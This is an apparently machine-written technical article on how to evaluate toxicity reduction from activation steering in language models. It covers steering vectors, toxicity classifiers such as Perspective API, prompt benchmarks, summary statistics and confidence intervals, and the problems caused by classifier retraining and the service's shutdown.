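# Measuring toxicity reduction in open-ended generation: classifier scores, prompt coherence and fluency

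## Activation steering and what an evaluation of it has to show

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes during generation, while leaving its trained parameters unchanged. Researchers have tried it on honesty, refusal of requests, sentiment and many other properties of text, and toxicity was among the early targets. To test whether it has worked, they usually let the model write freely and run the result through a toxicity classifier, a second model that returns a score or label for how toxic a text is. This free writing, known as open-ended generation, has no single correct answer to compare with, so the evaluation relies heavily on the classifier's score, which can be good even when the text is nonsense.

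### From prompt to continuation

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, divides this process into five steps. First, a tokenizer splits the text so far into tokens and looks up a number for each. Second, an embedding table turns each number into a vector, a list of numbers that often has more than a thousand entries. Third, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds information from the surrounding text to them. Fourth, the model uses the final vector at the end of the text to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fifth, a sampling rule picks either the most probable token or a random draw and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. The text a model generates after a prompt is its continuation.

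An activation is a vector representing the model's internal state for one token at one layer. Steering relies on the observation that some properties of text correspond roughly to directions in activation space, so that moving an activation one way makes the text more cheerful, for example, and moving it the opposite way makes it gloomier. How far this holds is disputed. Braun thinks it is almost certainly not true of every property, but finds plenty of evidence that it is approximately true of some, over a useful range.

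What counts as a sensible continuation depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, so it continues a prompt as if it were the opening of a document. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests. When Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, gave an instruction-tuned model the prompt "Tell a secret", it replied that it had no secrets to share. They steered the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. Steering towards a chosen concept barely affected the instruction-tuned versions, while steering away from toxicity had some effect on them, but less than on the base versions. A toxicity reduction in a base model is therefore poor evidence of how well steering would work on the chatbot built from it.

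### The difference-of-means vector

The simplest steering method needs two piles of text, one toxic and one not. The experimenter runs every text through the model, records the activations at one chosen layer, averages them within each pile and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on non-toxic texts) − (mean activation on toxic texts)

The vector v points from the toxic average to the non-toxic one. During generation, the program replaces the activation h at that layer by

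h ← h + αv

and the remaining layers carry on from the altered value. The number α is the steering strength. With α = 0 nothing changes; with α = 1 the push equals the whole gap between the two averages; a negative α pushes towards toxicity. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, state the same rule with v pointing towards the behaviour in question, so in their notation a reduction in toxicity would need a negative α. The sign is pure convention, but one to check before comparing two papers.

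Suppose, for example, that each activation has only two numbers, the toxic average is (3, 1) and the non-toxic average is (1, 2). Then v = (−2, 1). If the current activation is (2.5, 1.5), steering changes it to (0.5, 2.5) with α = 1 and to (−7.5, 6.5) with α = 5.

The method draws on two papers from 2023. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) took a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference back with a multiplier. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) instead averaged activations over a whole dataset and subtracted the average over general training text. It tested this by having GPT-2 Small, a base model, complete toxic comments from the halfway point, and compared a vector made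 from non-toxic comments with one made from "loving" text. The loving vector lowered toxicity most but also made the text the most positive in sentiment, while the non-toxic vector lowered toxicity with little change in sentiment. A difference of averages includes whatever separates the two datasets, and the multiplier α scales all of it.

The formula doesn't specify which layer to steer, among other choices. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs for every behaviour and model. They could shorten the search by ranking layers on how cleanly the two groups of training activations separate along v. In open-ended generation, the best of the top three layers recovered a median of 90 to 100% of the achievable gain, depending on whether they built the vector from the average over all the tokens of a response, its last token, or the last token before the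 response begins. They tested five behaviours, none of which was toxicity.

The experimenter must also decide which tokens to steer during generation. Steering every token is the usual choice, but it may be unnecessary. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token of Llama-3.1-8B with probability one half and kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction they got from steering every token. They did not construct their vector as a difference of means, so the figure may not hold for vectors constructed that way.

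### Why a large steering strength goes wrong

In the two-number example, suppose that ordinary text only produces activations with entries between 0 and 4. The point (0.5, 2.5) is inside that range, but (−7.5, 6.5) is far outside it. Training adjusted the later layers' parameters to give good predictions for the activations that real text produces, and it did not constrain what those layers do with other activations. When steering moves the activations that far out, the model picks its next token from distorted probabilities. That token becomes part of the text, so the next step starts from worse text, and the same steering vector is added again.

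Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, have evidence that keeping activations within their natural range matters for fluency. They trained a separate model on one billion activations from web text to learn what natural activations look like, then used it to move steered activations back towards that range. The resulting text was more fluent at the same level of steering effect. They tested sentiment, personas and assorted concepts but not toxicity, though nothing in the mechanism is specific to one property. They also observe that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation it modifies to have the intended effect.

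It is hard to tell from α alone how large the steering intervention is. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, scale their vector so that α = 1 corresponds to the gap between the two class averages. Luo and colleagues set α as a multiple of the average activation's length. Jorgensen and colleagues used a multiplier of 60 on GPT-2 Small in one experiment and 3 on Llama-2 7B in another. Readers can't compare α values across papers unless each paper gives the length of v and the typical length of h.

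### What a toxicity score measures

A common working definition of toxicity comes from the moderation of online comments. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, the home page of a widely used scoring service, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the conversation. People disagree about which comments fit this definition, which complicates any check against human judgement. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the service, deliberately chose the term "toxicity" over "abuse" and "hate speech".

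A classifier built on this definition learns from examples that people have labelled. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that launched Perspective, explains that the service scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. The score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the text as toxic, so 0.8 means that a reader would probably find it toxic, not that it is twice as toxic as a text that scores 0.4. Some researchers report the score itself, some report its logarithm, and others set a cut-off and count the texts on either side.

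### Three inoffensive outputs

This example uses the prompt "My neighbour borrowed my ladder again, and" and three continuations from a steered base model. The continuations and all the numbers below are invented.

| Continuation | Toxicity score | Free of toxicity (0–2) | Relevance (0–2) | Fluency (0–2) | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this time he brought it back with a jar of plum jam." | 0.03 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
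| "the heron is a wading bird with long legs." | 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "ladder ladder ladder ladder ladder ladder ladder" | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Only the first continuation is useful, yet it ranks last on the toxicity score. A steering method that answered every prompt with the sentence about herons would beat one that wrote about plum jam. The heron sentence is good English but has nothing to do with the prompt, so a fluency check alone would pass it. The row of ladders is loosely on topic but isn't grammatical English, and a check that counted words shared with the prompt might well pass it.

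The last column follows Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, who have a language model grade each response from 0 to 2 for the target concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. (In the table, freedom from toxicity takes the place of the target concept.) They combine the grades C, I and F as

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and set O to zero if any of the three is zero. That rule gives the herons and the ladders nothing, where a plain average would leave them with half marks or better. It also throws away the reason for the failure, which is why the separate grades belong in any report next to the combined one.

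Real outputs fail in these ways too. Macocco and colleagues steered a base model towards the concept "carrot" and got "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", over and over. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), some steered outputs became less toxic but also flatter, less coherent or more weakly related to the original continuation. Averages can show the same problem even when no single output is so plainly broken. Turner and colleagues steered the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT on random sets of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection for this purpose. Toxicity fell about 16%, from 0.134 to 0.112, but disfluency (lower is better) rose from 8.9 to 13.8, and relevance to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329. Some users would accept that trade-off, but they couldn't see it from the toxicity figures alone.

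These scores can also miss harmful content, which the three continuations don't show because all of them are harmless. A courteous, fluent and relevant answer that advises a reader to stop taking a prescribed medicine would get a low toxicity score and top grades for everything else. Eshraghi and colleagues report their own classifier scores as a comparison metric, "not as ground truth about whether specific outputs are harmful".

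An evaluation of steering has to test whether the text is less toxic, whether it still follows the prompt's subject or instructions (prompt adherence), whether it reads well, and whether people come to less harm as a result.

The evaluator should choose the prompts, sampling settings and classifier before seeing any scores, because choosing them later can bias the result. The evaluator then samples continuations from the same prompts without steering and at several values of α, and summarises their toxicity scores. A handful of prompts is not enough, because an average improvement can hide many individual failures. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that a steering vector of this family shifts behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50% of inputs. Next, the evaluator checks the classifier against human readers, since every later comparison depends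 on it, and then measures prompt adherence and fluency on the same continuations. Only after these steps can anyone compare two methods or choose a value of α.

It is easy to choose the wrong steering settings. Jorgensen and colleagues searched for the settings that minimised toxicity, but such a search can select settings that lower toxicity by making the model ignore the prompt. Herbster and colleagues, working on honesty and compassion, looked for the highest score on the target trait among settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-behaved baseline. Hundia and colleagues chose the steering strength α on one set of prompts and reported results on another, which guards against choosing a value that happens to suit only the first set. The question of harm is left until the end because answering it requires evidence about readers and uses, which scores computed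 from the text cannot provide.

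## Choosing prompts, sampling continuations and summarising the scores

The evaluator first chooses which prompts the model will continue. Many researchers use prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection that Turner and colleagues used to test OPT. How those prompts were selected affects every result obtained with them.

### Half-sentences from the web

For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) started from a large body of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences, kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long, and scored each one with Perspective API. Because toxic sentences are rare online and a random sample would have contained few, they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of toxicity score (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1), 100,000 in all. They removed non-English text, cut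 each remaining sentence in half by number of words, and scored the two halves separately. The first half is the prompt, which averages about 12 tokens.

Half of the whole sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 21,744 of the prompts did, against 77,272 that scored less. The toxic words usually fall in only one half of the sentence. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore come from sentences that scored as toxic. These prompts are harmless to read but may still lead a model towards an insult. Gehman and colleagues estimated that only 2.1% of the web pages themselves scored 0.5 or more. A model's toxicity on these prompts is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would be toxic on ordinary text, though it can still be used to compare two values of α.

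Researchers still use the collection. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, tested a form of activation steering on 500 of its toxic prompts. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used the collection to re-test DExperts, an older method that adjusts a model's token probabilities using one model trained on toxic comments and another trained on non-toxic comments. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) used about 1,199 "challenging" prompts from the collection and about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a newer set of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages that puts more weight on long prompts.

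Results on a challenging subset aren't comparable with results on a random sample. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five of their unmodified models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, while the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Steering has more toxicity to remove on prompts like these. Some of them were also selected because a continuation happened to score high, and they will score lower on the next run whatever the method does. The evaluator should therefore run the unsteered model again rather than reuse the scores from prompt selection.

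### Prompts closer to real use

In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) object that people don't normally use a chatbot by giving it half a sentence from a web page. Their dataset, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, instead contains 2,546 prompts from real conversations. They began with over a million conversations with 25 language models and kept the opening prompts whose replies scored above 0.5 on a hate-speech classifier, which left 6,571. They then gave these prompts to five open models and scored the new replies with Perspective API on six attributes, such as insult and threat. For each attribute, they kept the 1,000 prompts that ranked highest on average. Some of the prompts are jailbreaks, instructions written to get round a model's safety training.

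The prompts are realistically worded, but every one had already drawn a toxic reply from some model, so the average toxicity scores (18 out of 100 for Llama-2-70B-Chat and 59 for OpenChat 3.5) measure how models behave under provocation. Five models, including OpenChat, were used to rank the prompts, and the ranking favoured prompts on which they did badly. This puts them at a disadvantage in the results against models such as ChatGPT that were not used in the ranking.

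The other alternative is to use ordinary instructions. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) draws them from two public datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 (52,002 pairs of prompts and responses) and GPTeacher (3,922), on the grounds that RealToxicityPrompts suits older models that complete text but not those that follow instructions. The same criticism applies to some current work, such as that of Fereidouni and colleagues, who gave half-sentences to an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3. Switching to the base model would not solve the problem, because steering results from base models transfer poorly to instruction-tuned ones. Someone evaluating a chatbot should include ordinary instructions, if only to find out whether they produce any toxicity to reduce, and can add RealToxicityPrompts for comparison with earlier papers.

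### Settings to fix before sampling

**Toxic or non-toxic prompts.** Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used 10,000 non-toxic prompts because they were interested in users who receive harmful text unexpectedly. Toxic prompts leave more room to measure a reduction. With GPT-2 and 25 continuations per prompt, Gehman and colleagues got at least one toxic continuation from 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. The gap was wider in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), which used prompts from another benchmark, DecodingTrust. The reported "toxicity probability" for Llama 3.1 8B was 99% on toxic prompts and 20% on non-toxic ones, and for its instruction-tuned version it was 63% and 3%. An average over both kinds of prompt depends heavily on the mix, so the evaluator should report results for each kind separately. Toxic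 prompts also complicate the later check on prompt adherence, because the most faithful continuation of an insult may be another insult.

**Number of prompts.** Gehman and colleagues ran most methods on all 100,000 prompts, Liu and colleagues on 10,000, and Fereidouni and colleagues on 500. If half the prompts produce a toxic continuation, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 4.4 percentage points with 500 prompts and 1 point with 10,000. The prompts should be a random sample, and none should be used to build the steering vector. Fereidouni and colleagues shuffled the collection, set aside 500 toxic prompts for the evaluation, and built the vector from other prompts.

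The number of continuations sampled per prompt, k, is often 25, but Fereidouni and colleagues used 10 and Surana and colleagues used one. Two of the four common summary statistics depend strongly on k.

Gehman and colleagues generated continuations of 20 tokens, and many later papers do the same. A longer continuation gives the model more chances to write something toxic. If each stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 2% chance of containing an insult, 100 tokens would contain at least one about 10% of the time. The toxicity score may not rise in proportion, because a single rude phrase may raise it less in a long text than in a short one.

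Surana and colleagues raised the output limit from 20 to 30 tokens when they moved from RealToxicityPrompts to ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. The share of toxic outputs from DExperts rose from 0.0% to 1.5%. They attributed the rise to subtler hate speech, but the longer outputs may have contributed.

Steering can also change the length of the continuations. A three-word continuation has little room for toxic content, so the evaluator should report the average length at each value of α. A limit of 20 tokens can hide the breakdown described earlier, in which each bad token makes the next one worse. That limit may also cover little more than the opening pleasantries of a chatbot's reply.

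**Temperature and top-p.** The temperature T controls how randomly each token is chosen. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, the program picks that token with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and close to zero all k continuations come out the same. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which samples only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Gehman and colleagues used T = 1 and p = 0.9.

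Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last would begin an insult. A temperature of 0.5 cuts its probability to about 2%, and top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the token. Either change would lower toxicity without any steering, so the steered and unsteered runs need identical settings. Surana and colleagues list a penalty on repeated words among their settings for DExperts but not for plain GPT-2, which could explain some of the difference between the two.

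The classifier can score the continuation alone or the prompt and continuation together. If a toxic prompt is included, the score may stay high whatever the model writes, which makes steering look weaker than it is. If the prompt is left out, the classifier can miss toxicity that depends on it. For example, "animals that belong in a cage" could be a remark about a zoo, but after the prompt "The family next door are" it is an insult. A reasonable compromise is to score the continuation alone for the main result and check a sample with the prompts included.

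### Four summaries of the same scores

Suppose that there are n prompts with k continuations each, and that s_ij is the toxicity score of continuation j of prompt i. A continuation counts as toxic if its score is at least τ, which is usually 0.5. The four common summaries are:

mean toxicity = (sum of all s_ij) / (nk)

toxicity rate = (number of continuations with s_ij ≥ τ) / (nk)

expected maximum toxicity = (sum over prompts of max_j s_ij) / n

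toxicity probability = (number of prompts with max_j s_ij ≥ τ) / n

Gehman and colleagues introduced expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability for this task, with k = 25. They meant the first to measure how toxic the worst output is likely to be, and the second to measure how often toxic output appears.

In an example with two prompts and k = 4, the continuations of prompt A score 0.10, 0.20, 0.62 and 0.15, and those of prompt B score 0.05, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.45. The eight scores sum to 2.09, so the mean is 0.26. One of the eight continuations reaches 0.5, so the toxicity rate is 12.5%. The highest scores for prompts A and B are 0.62 and 0.45, which average 0.535. One of the two prompts has a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 50%.

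Now suppose that steering lowers the 0.62 to 0.48 and changes nothing else.

| Summary | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity | 0.261 | 0.244 | 7% |
| Toxicity rate | 12.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.535 | 0.465 | 13% |
| Toxicity probability | 50% | 0% | 100% |

All four rows describe the same small change. The 100% reductions depend on the threshold, because with τ = 0.4 the toxicity rate would have been 25% both before and after. An evaluator who reports a rate should therefore also report it at a second threshold, or show the whole distribution of scores.

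The choice matters with real results too. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, steered GPT-2 Large by adding a difference of means, but only when the current activation was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts with k = 25, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.39 to 0.33, or 15%, while toxicity probability fell from 0.25 to 0.16, or 36%. A reader who sees only one of these percentages will get a different idea of how well the method works. (Liu and colleagues had put the same unsteered model at 0.527, also with k = 25 and 20 tokens, and later rescoring by a changed classifier probably explains the gap.)

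Papers use the names of these statistics inconsistently. Singh and colleagues describe toxicity probability as the proportion of completions that are toxic, which is the toxicity rate. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the average score over many outputs, but report 98.75% for a model whose expected maximum is 0.84. An average can't be higher than the maximum of the same scores, so the 98.75% is probably the share of prompts or outputs above a threshold. To compare two papers, a reader needs to know the formula, threshold and k used in each.

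### Why k has to match

Drawing more continuations makes the mean and the toxicity rate more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. The other two summaries can rise but not fall, because an extra continuation never lowers the highest score for a prompt. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, without any prompt, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100.

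If a share r of continuations is toxic and every draw is independent, the chance that at least one of k is toxic is

1 − (1 − r)^k

| Toxicity rate r | k = 10 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% |

At a toxicity rate of 2%, raising k from 10 to 25 more than doubles the toxicity probability. The same relative reduction in toxicity rate also looks smaller on a more toxic model. With k = 25, halving the rate from 2% to 1% lowers the toxicity probability from 40% to 22%, while halving the rate from 10% to 5% lowers the probability only from 93% to 72%.

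The formula holds only if every prompt is equally risky, which is unrealistic. Suppose one prompt in 25 produces toxic text half the time and the others never do. The toxicity rate is still 2%, but the toxicity probability is now about 4%, whether k is 10 or 25. Reporting both statistics therefore shows whether toxicity is spread thinly across prompts or concentrated in a few.

Unequal values of k affected an early comparison. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, a slow method that uses a toxicity classifier to change activations. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability, 0.17, compared with 0.23 for a model trained further on non-toxic text. With k = 25, PPLM would have scored between 0.17 and 0.37, so either method could have had the lower score. The lower figure applies if the extra draws produce no toxic continuations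 for additional prompts, and the higher one, 1 − 0.83^2.5, applies if all prompts are equally likely to produce one.

Liu and colleagues later ran PPLM with k = 25 and got 0.518, almost the same as unsteered GPT-2's 0.520. The change in k is too small to explain the whole rise from 0.17. They also used a larger base model and retrained the classifier that guides PPLM.

An evaluator with 25 continuations per prompt can still compare results with a paper that used 10. If c of the 25 are toxic, the chance that a random 10 of them include at least one toxic continuation is

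1 − C(25 − c, 10) / C(25, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A prompt with a single toxic continuation counts as 1 at k = 25 and as 0.4 at k = 10. The average of these values over all prompts is the toxicity probability for k = 10.

### Models that are already close to zero

When the unsteered model is rarely toxic, there is little toxicity to reduce, and methods can differ by only a handful of texts (a floor effect). Fereidouni and colleagues lowered Gemma-3's toxicity rate from 6.52% to 0.48%, while DSAS, the method they were improving on, reached 3.52%. They generated 5,000 continuations per setting, so these rates correspond to 326, 24 and 176 toxic texts. Changing one of their own parameters lowered the rate from 0.48% to 0.40%, or from 24 texts to 20, and they rightly treat those two results as equivalent.

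Relative reductions become misleading when the toxicity rate is already close to zero. A fall from 24 toxic texts to 12 is a 50% reduction but a change of only 0.24 percentage points, which could easily come from chance or a few classifier errors. The evaluator should give the counts next to any percentage. Fereidouni and colleagues also report, for each method, the steering strength with the lowest toxicity rate among those that met their quality limits. The lowest of several noisy results tends to be lower than the same setting would give on new prompts, and with so few toxic texts, a chance difference of a few texts is a large share of the total.

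Mean toxicity still varies when the toxicity rate has reached zero, but a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is a difference between texts that hardly anyone would call toxic. Harder prompts or a larger sample are usually more informative. If ordinary instructions without steering produce no toxicity in a large sample, the evaluator should report that steering had nothing to reduce there.

### Intervals from resampled prompts

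Continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Ten continuations of a provocative prompt may all be toxic, and they give less information about the model than one continuation of each of ten different prompts. A confidence interval that treats all continuations as independent will therefore be too narrow.

For mean toxicity and the toxicity rate, the size of the error depends on the correlation ρ between two continuations of the same prompt. The true standard error is larger than the naive one by a factor of

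√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9. With k = 25 and ρ = 0.4, it is 3.3. Factors of this size occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with showing that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. The formula also shows that 5,000 prompts with one continuation each estimate these two statistics more precisely than 500 prompts with ten, though both designs use 5,000 continuations.

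The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ, because resampling whole prompts takes it into account. The procedure, a form of the bootstrap, works for all four summaries:

1. Keep the k scores of each prompt together as one group.
2. Draw n groups at random from the n available, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the summary on the groups drawn.
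4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take the values at 2.5% and 97.5% as the ends of a 95% interval.

To compare steered and unsteered text, the evaluator puts both sets of scores for a prompt in the same group and computes the difference in step 3. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce toxic text under both conditions, and this pairing removes much of that variation. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the result is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts and the sampling of text.

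Fereidouni and colleagues cite their 5,000 continuations per setting as evidence of reliability, but give no interval for toxicity. Those continuations come from 500 prompts. If ρ, the correlation between continuations of the same prompt, were 0.3, the approximate 95% intervals would be 5.2% to 7.8% for the unsteered model, 2.5% to 4.5% for DSAS and 0.1% to 0.9% for their own method. These intervals don't overlap, so their main result would still hold.

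Resampling fails when there are no toxic continuations, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. A common rule is to set the upper 95% limit at about 3/n, where n is the number of independent prompts. Surana and colleagues found that 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations and 0.0% of DExperts' were toxic, with one continuation per prompt, but they don't state how many prompts they used. With 100 prompts, a count of zero would give an upper limit of about 3%, not far below GPT-2's rate, while with 10,000 the limit would be about 0.03%.

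## Choosing a toxicity classifier and keeping it fixed

A confidence interval from resampled prompts accounts for chance in the choice of prompts and the sampling of text. It doesn't account for the shift in every score that can occur when the classifier's owner retrains it. For most of the past decade, researchers measured toxicity with a service that changed in this way and is about to close.

### How Perspective became the standard

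Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They attribute its popularity partly to convenience, since it was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and returned a single number between 0 and 1. Google's backing gave it credibility. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that adds new models over time, then relied on it. Anyone who wanted to compare results with either benchmark had to use Perspective too. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it became the standard because it was already the common reference point, and not necessarily because it was the most valid tool.

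According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw handled requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with migration.

After the closure, nobody will be able to score new continuations with Perspective. To compare a new steering method with a published one, researchers will need the older method's continuations so that they can score both sets with another classifier. If a paper released only summary statistics, nobody will be able to check them. Users already cannot call the version of Perspective used in a 2020 paper, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers.

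Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and archived the scores. They obtained scores for about 5.9 million of 6.2 million texts, and most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. The archive contains 198,231 texts from RealToxicityPrompts, about two per prompt, and 847,420 from PolygloToxicityPrompts. Each record has six scores (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat), the time of the query and an identifier, but not the text, which users have to fetch from the original dataset.

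An evaluator can run a replacement classifier on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive has no scores for new continuations, and it preserves only the 2026 version of the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it for historical comparison only. Anyone who still has access to Perspective can use the remaining weeks to score their stored continuations, both steered and unsteered, and publish the results with the date.

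### The same texts scored twice

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much the retraining changed Perspective's scores. They took texts with published Perspective scores, scored them again and compared the results. The texts were identical, so any difference came from the classifier.

"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The published scores dated from before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, only 5,228 still did.

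Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose sharply for some prompts with swear words inside longer compound words. The newer model may well have been better, but its scores were not comparable with the old ones.

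The changes also affected HELM's ranking of 37 models. Each model had generated five continuations for each of the same 1,000 prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored those continuations in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, 13 models had a different toxicity rate and 24 had a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, because its rate fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The scores of recently added models did not change, so a model's rank had depended partly on when HELM scored it.

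Rescoring also changed the results of methods for reducing toxicity. UDDIA, which adjusts a model's output during generation, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but the same continuations scored 0.236 a few months later, a fall of 29%. That is about twice the 15% reduction in the same statistic that Singh and colleagues reported for steering. The UDDIA paper had also compared its recent scores with baseline scores copied from the 2021 DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had in the published comparison.

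The prompts need rescoring as well. RealToxicityPrompts comes with a score for every prompt, but combining those scores with new scores for the continuations mixes two versions of the classifier. Using the models from the original RealToxicityPrompts study, Pozzobon and colleagues found higher toxicity when they rescored both prompts and continuations than when they rescored only the continuations, especially for toxic prompts. A likely reason is that the old scores left thousands of harmless prompts, such as the one about the football club, in the toxic group.

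### The alternatives

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. The table compares the main options.

| Classifier | Input | Output | Training data | Can a user fix the version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Text, of which it scores the first 501 characters | Toxicity and five related scores | Comments with human ratings, collected by Jigsaw | No |
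| s-nlp RoBERTa classifier | English text | Scores for "neutral" and "toxic" | About 2 million comments from three Jigsaw datasets | Yes |
| Detoxify | Text, in up to seven languages | Toxicity and several related scores | The same three Jigsaw datasets | Yes, by saving the weights |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Text or images | An overall flag and scores for 13 categories | Only partly described | Only as long as OpenAI offers a dated version |
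| Guard models | Text and a written policy | A verdict under that policy | Depends on the model | Yes, if the user also saves the policy |
| LLM judge | Text and a grading prompt | Whatever the prompt asks for | Mostly general text | Yes for downloadable models, if the user also saves the prompt |

The s-nlp classifier is the easiest to keep fixed. *Toxicity Classification Model* describes it as a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, further trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. Its download page, *roberta_toxicity_classifier*, lists 14 changes, each with an identifying code. A program that requests the model by one of these codes gets the same files every time, and a local copy remains usable if the online files are deleted.

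Detoxify needs more care. Hanu's *Detoxify* offers three models, "original", "unbiased" and "multilingual", and warns that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library. A model's name also doesn't identify its weights, because the developers can replace them. According to a copy of the project's change log on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, they did so for "unbiased" in September 2021, using a model trained on more data. Unitary's *Detoxify* (2020), an archived release, preserves version 0.5.1 of the code, but at 248 kilobytes it is far too small to contain the weights. The evaluator should save the weights file that the program loaded.

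OpenAI's moderation endpoint raises a different problem, because it has no toxicity score. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* lists its 13 categories, which include harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. Harassment is probably the closest to toxicity, but an evaluator could instead take the highest of several category scores, which would give a different toxicity rate. The example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, requests "omni-moderation-latest", a name that OpenAI can assign to a new model at any time. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* mentions a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. The dated version is the better choice if the service still accepts it, though OpenAI could withdraw it, as Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective.

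Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models trained to check text against a policy, which the user can write. An evaluator could switch to a guard model and keep Perspective's definition of toxicity by putting it in the policy. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the policy. A small change in the policy's wording can have the same effect as retraining the classifier, and people seldom keep track of prompt versions.

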